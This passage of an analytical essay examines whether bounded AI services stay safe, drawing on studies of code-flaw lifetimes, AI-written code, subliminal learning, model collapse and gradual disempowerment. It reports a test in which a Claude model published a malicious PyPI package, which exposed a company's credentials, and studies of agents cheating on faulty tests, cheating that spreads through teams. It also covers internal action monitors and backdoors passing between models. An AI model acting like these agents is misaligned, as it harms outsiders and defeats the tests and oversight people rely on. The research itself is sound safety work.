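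Across all the projects, a vulnerability stayed in the code for 1,501 days on average, or just over four years. The average was about two years in Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome browser), about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL, and nearly nine in the network tool Tcpdump.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the pattern of radioactive decay. The share of flaws that last longer than t days is then

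e^(−t/1501).

Half the flaws are gone after 1,041 days, a little under three years. About 23% last more than six years, and about 9% last more than ten. Under this distribution, the time a flaw has already lasted doesn't affect how much longer it will last. A five-year-old flaw will last about four more years on average, the same as a new one.

These figures cover only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found and fixed, so the true average is probably longer. They also exclude the time after the fix enters the project's own code, when computers that haven't installed the update still have the flaw. A fixed flaw may also return. In one Linux case, a programmer removed a flaw while tidying up, without recording it as a security problem, and a new feature brought it back six months later.

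The average age of the flaws that programmers fixed rose by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that programmers add new flaws at least as fast as they remove old ones. The rise could instead be good news if programmers were removing old flaws faster than they added new ones, but the researchers would then expect the shape of the age distribution to change, and it stayed exponential. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), a later study, measures the time from the first flawed release to the first corrected one and reports that the average has risen by 85% in recent years.

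Security researchers look for vulnerabilities, and some earn money by finding them. But nobody is searching hospital software for a rule that will work badly if the waiting list doubles, so that kind of fault may well last until it causes harm.

### Code written by AI agents

AI agents have contributed to public software projects in large numbers only since about 2025, so nobody can yet calculate a four-year average for their code. Researchers have tracked this code only for months, and their results seem at first to conflict.

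In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested the common worry that projects accept AI-written code quickly and soon have to rewrite it. They followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects for at least five months. With each accepted contribution weighted equally, later changes had altered or deleted 34.5% of human-written lines. The same was true of 24.1% of lines from assistants that a developer supervises, such as GitHub Copilot, and 38.0% of lines from Devin, an agent that its maker sells as an autonomous engineer.

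The result depends partly on whether one counts lines or contributions. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project that receives one contribution of 10,000 lines and 99 contributions of 10 lines each. If somebody reformats the large one a week later and nobody touches the others, 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the contributions have.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, a follow-up by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), analysed the same code in 88 ways. Code from supervised assistants tended to last longer than human code, and the choice of method changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction. Devin's code appeared to change sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, but in only 3 once the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. They found no difference between Devin's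 code and human code within the same project. The evidence therefore gives little reason to think that projects replace AI-written code sooner than human code.

However, code can survive because it is good or because nobody has looked at it. The shortest-first rule would count as a long survivor in all of these analyses. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) therefore also recorded why code changed in 182 projects over 13 months. Agents' lines were about as likely to change as human lines overall, but within 180 days of acceptance, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. An automated scanner also produced about 1.5 times as many severe security warnings per line for the agents' contributions as for the human ones.

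That difference in bug fixes is less certain than it looks. When Rahman and colleagues reran the analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they identified bug fixes. Maintainers may also check agents' code more closely and so find more of its bugs. The scanner's warnings don't depend on how closely maintainers check the code, though some will be false alarms.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined about 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 projects and found 484,366 problems. Nearly nine in ten, such as unused variables, only made the code harder to maintain. Of the problems the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code.

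The share of problems that remained hardly depended on age. It was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If maintainers were removing problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would be left. Most problems seem to disappear early and the rest seem to stay for a long time, although the older and newer problems come from different mixtures of projects and tools. In one project, the maintainer removed an unused variable the next day. In another, Devin had added a web request with no time limit in December 2024, so the program could wait forever if the server never replied. The problem was still there when Liu and colleagues checked in 2026.

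Liu and colleagues studied only AI-written changes, so their work can't show whether people would have done better. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared AI and human code directly. They collected 787,562 human-written functions, small units of a program that each do one job, and had AI models write each one again from its description. The AI versions were about half as long. In Python and Java, they had more security problems than the human versions, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the human versions had more of the severe ones.

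The comparison isn't entirely even, because the human functions came from real projects and had often been through years of revision, while the models saw only a short description. The models were also old, including the one behind the first version of ChatGPT. Improta and colleagues later tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and their scanner reported security problems in about a third of its answers. But they deliberately chose tasks that tend to produce flaws, so the rate on ordinary work is probably lower.

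### A harmful package on a public repository

Code can also reach strangers within minutes, as it did during one of the 2026 security tests in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic gives the fullest account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

The test was a narrow task with a time limit, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet.

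The model decided to reach its target by publishing a package containing harmful code on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It spent much of the session trying to open an account there, then uploaded the package. Fifteen computers outside the test installed and ran it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages in isolation to check them. One company's scanner nevertheless exposed its login details, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

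PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. The model was preparing another one when its session timed out, so the time limit prevented some harm, but it had no effect on the package that was already public. If PyPI had left that package up, it could have kept infecting the computers of anyone who installed it, including programmers with no connection to security testing.

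Removing the package stopped new installations, but it didn't delete copies that people had already downloaded. It also didn't invalidate the stolen login details, because only the company could do that by changing them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's staff found the incident only in late July, when they searched 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach. The affected organisations they managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

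In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model fault, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. By September it had changed its view. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the session, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. In reruns, the model kept pursuing the plan despite hints that the internet was real, but it didn't upload the package by the original route when told this unambiguously.

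Anthropic found no sign that the model had any goal beyond the exercise. The model had no information that the security company existed when it published the package. A short-term objective would not have prevented this, because harm to outsiders did not affect whether the model completed its task.

The harm was limited partly because PyPI checks for malicious packages and because the only known victims were companies that study them. A hospital's private software has no such protection, and a malware scanner would not flag the shortest-first rule.

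### Designs that people have to build

Drexler uses engineering design as a test case for his claim that AI services can be both very capable and safe. He chooses it because, like the work people fear giving to a powerful AI agent, it requires planning how to use resources to reach a goal in the physical world.

He answers that engineers already divide such work into smaller tasks, none of which needs an agent with goals of its own. Suppose the hospital wants a new ventilator, a machine that helps patients breathe. One AI service could turn the doctors' wishes into a list of requirements, a second could propose layouts, a third could simulate the airflow, and a fourth could estimate the cost. Doctors and engineers would then compare the results and choose. The airflow service receives a layout and returns numbers, and plays no part in deciding whether to build the machine.

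Drexler doesn't think human oversight would slow this process much. He regards oversight as part of what makes the design valuable, since the machine has to suit the people who will use it. Models that predict people's likely objections could also help them notice problems.

Dividing the work makes it harder for any one service to pursue its own plan, but faults in how the parts work together can be missed. One service might choose an alarm that is just loud enough for a busy ward, while another chooses a thick case that is easy to clean. Each part meets its own requirements, but the case muffles the alarm, so somebody has to test the whole machine.

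As Drexler concedes, oversight also doesn't stop people from choosing harmful products. They have done so without AI. Companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, although doctors already knew lead was poisonous, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

Still, a manufacturer has many chances to stop, because it has to build a prototype, satisfy regulators and order parts for each batch. If nurses report that they can't hear the alarm on the first 200 ventilators, the manufacturer can change the case before it makes the next one. The machines already in use may last for years, but no more will be made unless somebody decides to make them.

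### Designs that copy themselves

Living things can reproduce without anyone deciding to copy them. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI to design bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Their models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learn patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. The models generated complete genomes, the full sets of genetic instructions for a virus, using a well-known phage called ΦX174 as a template. The researchers tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working phages.

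Some of these phages grew faster than ΦX174, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174. The researchers hope that such phages could eventually treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

As a precaution, the models' developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants from the training data. ΦX174 infects only certain bacteria, and scientists have worked with it safely for decades. The team also used harmless laboratory bacteria as hosts. These are good reasons to think this project was safe, but another project would need its own precautions.

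A limit on output size would have made little difference here. The genome of ΦX174 has about 5,400 letters, each one of four possibilities, so writing the genome down takes about 10,800 bits. The hospital's scheduling program could be 300 times as long.

People still chose which genomes to build, which is the human decision that Drexler relies on. But a working phage keeps multiplying for as long as it finds suitable bacteria, and it can mutate, so its descendants may differ from the design that people approved. The main limits on its spread are which bacteria it can infect and where they live, and the length of the AI system's run affects neither.

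Testing is harder for the same reason. About 95% of the designs failed, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones would work without making them. An engineer can switch off a faulty ventilator prototype and take it apart, but testing a self-copying design may produce the first copies. The laboratory therefore has to be able to contain them before anyone knows whether the design works.

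## AI systems that produce other AI systems

A phage can multiply and mutate, but unlike an AI system, it can't take on a new task. Suppose the hospital no longer wants to keep ordering changes to its scheduling program and asks the coding service for an agent instead. The agent would read the waiting list every night, make the schedule and repair its own code when something went wrong. The service builds the agent in four hours and stops, but the hospital now owns a system that chooses its own actions, perhaps for ten years.

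### Services that can build agents

Drexler accepted that bounded AI services could build systems that are not bounded. A full range of AI services would include services that build useful agents with stable, bounded abilities, and people could use the same services to build general agents that act on their own and modify themselves. He wrote that such agents could threaten humanity's survival if nobody directed or constrained them properly.

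In Bostrom's scenario, one agent becomes far more capable than everyone else, and people have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. Drexler instead expects very capable AI services to come first, because the tools that could build such an agent could also build those services. The agent would then appear in a world that already had expert AI advisers and AI security systems. People could give those systems "arbitrarily large advantages in resources", and the agent would have no special powers if everyone else could match it.

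The order is plausible, but the argument shows only that people could build the defences first. Somebody also has to install them everywhere the agent might act. PyPI's automatic checks caught the harmful package that a Claude model published in 2026, as Drexler would hope, but the affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

AI companies already run security services of this kind on their own agents. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its internal work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. A monitor checked every action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month.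 A second monitor checks finished work, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week and passing the 50 or so most urgent to people, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*.

These figures measure how often the monitors stepped in, so they can't show how often the monitors missed something. They cover only agents on Anthropic's own systems.

It is also unclear whether people will give the defenders the advantage in resources that Drexler has in mind. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. This share understates the effort, because Anthropic counted work as capability research when it served safety and capability equally, and safety research often needs less computing. Safety research also isn't quite the same as a security service, but 6% is still far from an overwhelming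 advantage.

### When bounded runs don't add up to a bounded process

Drexler also argues that every task in AI development, including improving developers' tools, has limits on time and resources, so no single task gives a system much reason to seek power. Even if he is right about each task, there may be no limit on the total time and resources that the tasks use.

Suppose the hospital's agent may call the coding service for repairs, and each repair may call for others. One run fixes the program, a second writes new tests, and a third deals with a fault that the tests uncovered. Let m be the average number of further runs that each run starts. The first run leads to m runs on average, those lead to m² more, and so on. The expected total is

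1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. With m = 0.9 the total is 10 runs, and with m = 0.99 it is 100. At four hours each, a hundred runs take 400 hours of work, although every one of them stopped on time.

At m = 1 the sum is infinite. A particular chain of runs may still die out, because some runs start no others, but a few chains become so long that the average is infinite. When m is above 1, the chain can grow quickly. If m is 1.1 and each run starts its successors as it finishes, the fiftieth generation comes a little over eight days after the first and has about 117 runs on average.

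It would be hard to know whether m, the average number of new runs each run starts, is above or below 1 in a real system. If the developers count 95 new runs from 100, chance could easily produce that count whether the true value of m is 0.85 or 1.05. The expected total is about seven runs in the first case and infinite in the second. The value can also change after testing. Repairs lead to more repairs when something unusual is happening, so m might be 0.5 while the hospital is quiet and 1.2 in year six, when the waiting list doubles.

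The hospital could set a shared budget of forty hours for the first run and everything that follows from it, with each run passing on only part of the time left. The total then can't exceed forty hours, whatever m is, provided the budget covers every way one run can lead to another.

### What a rule against new runs would have to cover

The simplest rule forbids a run from calling another AI system. Under that rule, a run could still leave behind a scheduled job, which starts a program at set times. A job that starts the agent at two every morning will start it more than 3,600 times in ten years. The rule therefore has to cover anything that can start a run later, including a program that calls an AI system whenever an error occurs.

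Other artifacts only influence runs that people would start anyway. Some AI systems save notes, called memories, for later runs to read. Many software projects also contain instruction files, which are plain text files that coding agents read before they begin work. Such a file may list the commands for running the tests or the folders to leave alone, and any agent that works on the project later may follow it, even one from another company.

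A true and helpful note could still cause trouble at the hospital later. In the first run, the AI notices that one test requires the shortest operation to come first, so it writes in the instruction file, "Don't change the sorting order, or the tests will fail." In year six, the hospital asks the AI in a new run to shorten the longest waits. The AI reads the note, leaves the order alone and makes a smaller change that hardly helps.

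The note started no runs, so it adds nothing to m, but it can still last a long time. If each run that edits the file has a 99% chance of keeping the note, its expected life is 100 runs, by the sum above.

Notes also weaken two protections from earlier proposals. Drexler wanted developers to freeze a service before release, but a frozen service that reads a changing file may still behave differently from the tested version. If developers train a system over a series of runs that share notes, training can reward the system for a note that helps three runs later, so Carlsmith's incentivized episode covers the whole series.

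If notes were banned, each run would have to work everything out again, and it might miss one of the forty places where the number of operating rooms appears in the program. It seems better to treat memories and instruction files as artifacts in their own right and have people or AI reviewers read them before the next run uses them.

Training data and trained models are harder for a rule to cover. Suppose a run writes 10,000 sample answers, and a developer uses them a year later to train a new model. The run didn't call or schedule anything or leave any instructions, yet it helped shape a system that may run millions of times. Almost any published text could end up in some model's training data, so a rule that covered all potential training data would forbid nearly all output.

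### How much of AI development AI systems do

For now, people are still involved in producing each new generation of AI systems, though they do less of the work than before. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

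According to IT之家, Anthropic got these numbers by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models graded how far AI had automated it. These models were grading the work of AI systems, and they may have been too generous or too harsh.

Outside evidence suggests that AI's contribution to building AI matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80%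 of the current speed-up to help from AI. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such a speed-up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Earlier in the week that the article was published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had already crossed it.

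OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to release a system. This arrangement is closer to Drexler's picture of bounded services.

The next step would be an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this recursive self-improvement and adds, "We are not there yet". Anthropic worries, in a
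passage quoted by The Decoder, that rare faults in a system's aims could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood". They would compound only if each generation passed on at least as much of a fault as it received. If each passed on half, about 3% of the original fault would remain after five generations. The risk therefore depends on how models pass on traits, which they can do through data where nobody would look for them.

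### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a second model, the student, on the lists. The lists never mention cats, but the student may answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

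The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a copy of the Qwen model was trained on a million number sequences generated by a Qwen teacher model with a preference for cats. It then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model, from a different company, was trained on the same sequences and named the cat in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

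The student has to resemble the teacher because a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a tiny model might have only two weights, a and b. It answers one question with a + 2b and another with a − b, and neither question is about cats. If teaching the model to love cats raises a by 3 and lowers b by 1, then as a side effect its answer to the first question rises by 1 and its answer to the second by 4.

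A student with the original weights then learns to copy those two answers. Training usually changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the weight's effect on the answer. The first question moves (a, b) by (1, 2), and the second moves them by 4 × (1, −1), or (4, −4). The total is (5, −2), which is in almost the same direction as the teacher's change of (3, −1), so the student has moved towards loving cats by copying answers about something else.

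The same thing holds for larger models, at least at the start. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of how much each weight affects each answer. The answers change by about Jd, and the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't show in the answers at all.

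In a model that started from different weights, a and b would have different functions, so the same step could have any effect. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that even when the student and teacher start from the same weights, the proof's guarantee covers only the student's first step. Later steps may diverge from the teacher's change, especially if the teacher's weights have changed a lot.

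*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a small image-recognition experiment that involves no language. The teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits, but it also has spare outputs that nobody trains. These change anyway, because they share the network's inner layers. A student network with the same starting weights learns only to copy the spare outputs on random noise. Its training includes no digits or labels, but it picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

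### How far traits travel

Later work has loosened the condition that teacher and student share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests on small language models and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no favourite animal. They counted a transfer when a student gave its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did.

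| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Typical (median) rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start is therefore not strictly necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without one.

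The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they adjusted all of a small model's weights with the most basic training method, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier results in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal, which suggests their order matters. But Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. The new lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

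A teacher model can pass on skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated requests. A student from the same model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student from a different model scored about the same as its control (9.5% against 9.3%). The paper also reports that backdoors can pass to a student this way. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger will miss it.

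### Reading the training data

A careful reviewer might reject lists of numbers because they are odd training data, but ordinary prose is harder to reject. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model that preferred a particular animal rewrite sentences without changing their meaning, and filtered out rewrites that strayed from the original. Training on the rest still increased student models' preference for that animal, by up to 19 percentage points. The preference increased even when the text contradicted it.

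In some training, the student model writes the text and the teacher model supplies only the probability it would give to each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that the teacher's preferences pass to the student this way too, even though a reviewer reading the text would find only the student's own writing.

Reading the data is still worthwhile because it can catch false statements, private information and examples of bad behaviour, but it can't show that the data is free of the teacher's traits. Suppose the developer trains the hospital's agent on 11,000 answers from an older version that habitually puts the quickest job first. None of the answers concerns scheduling, so a reviewer might find nothing wrong with them, and the new agent might pick up the habit anyway. This is a guess, since nobody has tested that trait and most experiments so far have used simple ones such as a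 favourite animal. But Gisler and colleagues note that earlier work had passed on misaligned behaviour through number lists, code and worked mathematics.

Knowing which model wrote the data would help more. If the teacher and the student come from the same model, as they often do when a company uses one version to train the next, developers should expect the teacher's faults to carry over and test the teacher as well as the student. Testers will find only the faults they think to look for. Researchers found the preference for cats because they had put it there and knew what to ask.

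Developers could also choose a teacher from another model family, which weakens the effect without removing it. Drexler proposed a more drastic method for when people don't trust the system doing the development work, in which untrusted systems compete to produce the shortest description of a program that can learn many tasks. Anything the program didn't need for learning would make the description longer, so competition would tend to remove it. People would then train the program from scratch on data they chose. The program would share no starting weights with the system that wrote it, so the strongest form of subliminal learning shouldn't occur, but developers would have to pay for most of the training again.

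## Many small contributions to one shared system

People can test a trained model as a whole before they use it, but they may never get that chance with the hospital's scheduling program. By its tenth year, a thousand separate runs may have changed it, each adding a few lines to what earlier runs left. Reviewers approved each change without anyone reviewing them all together.

A cumulative effect is a change in a shared system that comes from many bounded contributions. Each contribution is acceptable to its own reviewer, but nobody has reviewed the combined result. The shared system could be a program, a field of research, the text that future models learn from, or an economy. Cumulative effects can arise when rare flaws add up, contributions interact, or later contributions copy earlier ones.

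### Rare flaws in many changes

Suppose a program is built from 1,000 changes, and each has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious flaw that its reviewer misses. If the flaws occur independently, the chance that no change contains one is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the program has about a 63% chance of containing at least one.

To bring that 63% down to 1%, the chance per change would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Confirming with 95% confidence that reviewers were that good would be hard, because someone would have to check about 300,000 approved changes and find nothing wrong with any of them.

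Changes written by the same AI model aren't independent, because they share its blind spots. Suppose the thousand changes come in ten batches of 100, and a blind spot has a 0.1% chance of spoiling a whole batch. The chance of any flaw drops to about 1%, but a spoiled batch gives the program a hundred flaws at once. The expected number of flaws is one either way. A hundred similar flaws may also be easier to find, since finding one shows people what to look for.

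People also fix flaws. In the long run, the average number of flaws in a program is the number added each year multiplied by the average number of years each one lasts. If the hospital accepts 1,000 changes a year, they add one serious flaw. If flaws last about four years, as security vulnerabilities did in the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, the program will contain about four at any time. Doubling the number of changes raises this to about eight, unless people also start finding flaws faster.

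### Pairs of components

Contributions can also cause problems together when none of them is flawed. In one run, the AI adds a rule that moves a patient to the front of the queue after three postponements, and stores the number of postponements in the patient's record. Months later, another run fixes outdated records by replacing each one every night with a fresh copy from the central database. Both changes pass their tests. But the fresh copy doesn't include the count, so it resets to zero every night and no patient ever reaches three.

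A program with 1,000 components has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs that might interact like this. With 2,000 components it has 1,999,000, so doubling the program roughly quadruples the pairs. Whoever reviews the thousandth component would have to consider it alongside 999 others. (Bleach and ammonia were a small case of the same problem.)

Most pairs never affect each other, and good programmers try to keep it that way. If each component exchanges data with only five others, there are 2,500 connections to check. That list would omit the postponement rule and the nightly copy, though, because neither uses the other and they interact only through the patient's record.

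AI tools have recently begun to search for odd combinations in real software. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program with many billions of installations. His *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes a stream of reports in which AI models have combined curl's options in ways that do something unexpected. He thinks most of these combinations are very unlikely in real use. So a mature program seems to have many interactions, but few that matter.

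### Old code as a guide for new code

An AI coding assistant reads the surrounding code before it writes, so an old defect can lead to a new one. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with commented-out code, which a programmer has marked as a comment so that the computer ignores it. An assistant still reads this code. Nearly half of the 6,403 popular Python projects they examined had commented-out code with a defect that a scanner could detect.

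The experiment used 1,000 files that each contained a known defect. The defective lines were cut out and put back as a comment near the gap, and an assistant was then asked to fill the gap. The experiment tested two assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, each with two models.

Even without the comment, the assistants reintroduced the original defect in 394 to 589 of the 1,000 files, depending on the assistant and model. Adding the comment raised the number by 21% to 25% on average, and in the worst case from 416 to 658. Harmless commented-out code of the same length had less effect. The number still rose when the researchers deleted half of the defective comment or labelled it "Vulnerable". Telling the assistants not to refer to the comment removed at most 22% of the defects.

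The experiment tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are old models, and newer ones may be less easily misled. It used only places where a person had already made the mistake, so the high starting rates don't apply to ordinary work. It also covered only one round of copying. Defects multiply only if each one leads, on average, to more than one new defect before somebody removes it, and the experiment doesn't measure that.

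### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share a project also see what happened to their teammates' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

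When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's last submission and marked it accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

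Rejecting the cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer accepted only one of 172 cheats. The other 171 stayed in the record with the label "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record cheated. Every correct program failed the test, so a rejected cheat still showed readers how to pass it. A review can keep a bad contribution out of the product but leave it where later agents will learn from it. Deleting rejected work from the record might solve this, but Vaid hasn't tested that.

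Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. In the first round after that, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

Other results are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also greatly reduced cheating if they came before the cheat was accepted. In one experiment with a single cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they got no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

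The habit didn't always last, either. When agents went straight on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, and no task could be completed honestly, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. They are better evidence that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a team.

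### Training on generated text

Copying can also happen through training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. The text got worse with each generation, a decline they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

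Rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions an unusual operation, and the next model learns from a thousand generated sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, by the same calculation as for the hospital's changes. Once the operation is missing from the data, later models cannot learn about it.

This result led to worries that AI-written text on the internet would ruin future models, but it depended heavily on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each generation, the models declined much less. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that their language models stopped getting worse when they kept all the earlier data and added the generated text to it, which is closer to what happens on the internet.

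They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight line or plane to data. If each generation replaces the data, the error that training adds grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large. If the data accumulates, the error grows at most like

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the error of the first generation. Collapse is therefore avoidable as long as developers keep the human data. Keeping it doesn't rule out subliminal learning, which can happen without any general loss of quality.

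### More work than reviewers can handle

The 0.1% in the hospital example depends on reviewers working equally well however much they have to read. Suppose the number of changes doubles to 2,000, so reviewers have half as long for each one and miss serious flaws twice as often. The expected number of serious flaws rises from one to four, and the chance of at least one rises from 63% to 98%.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to avoid something similar. It received about 800 papers in each of the last two years. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, and perhaps many more if it did nothing.

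STOC therefore limited each author to five papers, made submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. Even with the limit, its public list showed 1,665 papers in early November. Some may since have dropped out, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat a paper as withdrawn if its video didn't arrive by November 16. The committee is worried that it can't discuss so many papers properly, though many may be excellent, and that authors may be unable to answer questions about their own results.

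The curl project has had a similar experience with reports of security flaws. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of May 18, 2026 that it had received 18 in one day that month, as many as it used to get in two months. Much of the early trouble with AI-written reports was that they described flaws that didn't exist. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says such reports have practically disappeared since the spring. The new ones are usually accurate, which makes them harder to deal with because somebody has to work through each one.

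Stenberg's slides for a talk in October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), include an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Just assessing them, at half an hour each, would take engineers 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society, the largest shared system, through small steps, without any AI system seizing power. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people control them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people influence even when nobody has designed a way for them to use it.

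As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. People who earn less have less say over what companies produce. Companies that need fewer people have less reason to consider them, and may use their wealth to shape culture and politics in ways that speed up the change. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an irreversible loss of human influence, which they consider an existential catastrophe.

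The hospital is a small example. Its old scheduling method relied on clerks to phone patients, and a clerk who had to tell the same person about a third postponement had good reason to complain. When the program replaced the clerks, their complaints stopped too, though nobody had decided to remove them. Unlike in the earlier cases, every contribution here may work as intended, so reviewing each one more carefully wouldn't help.

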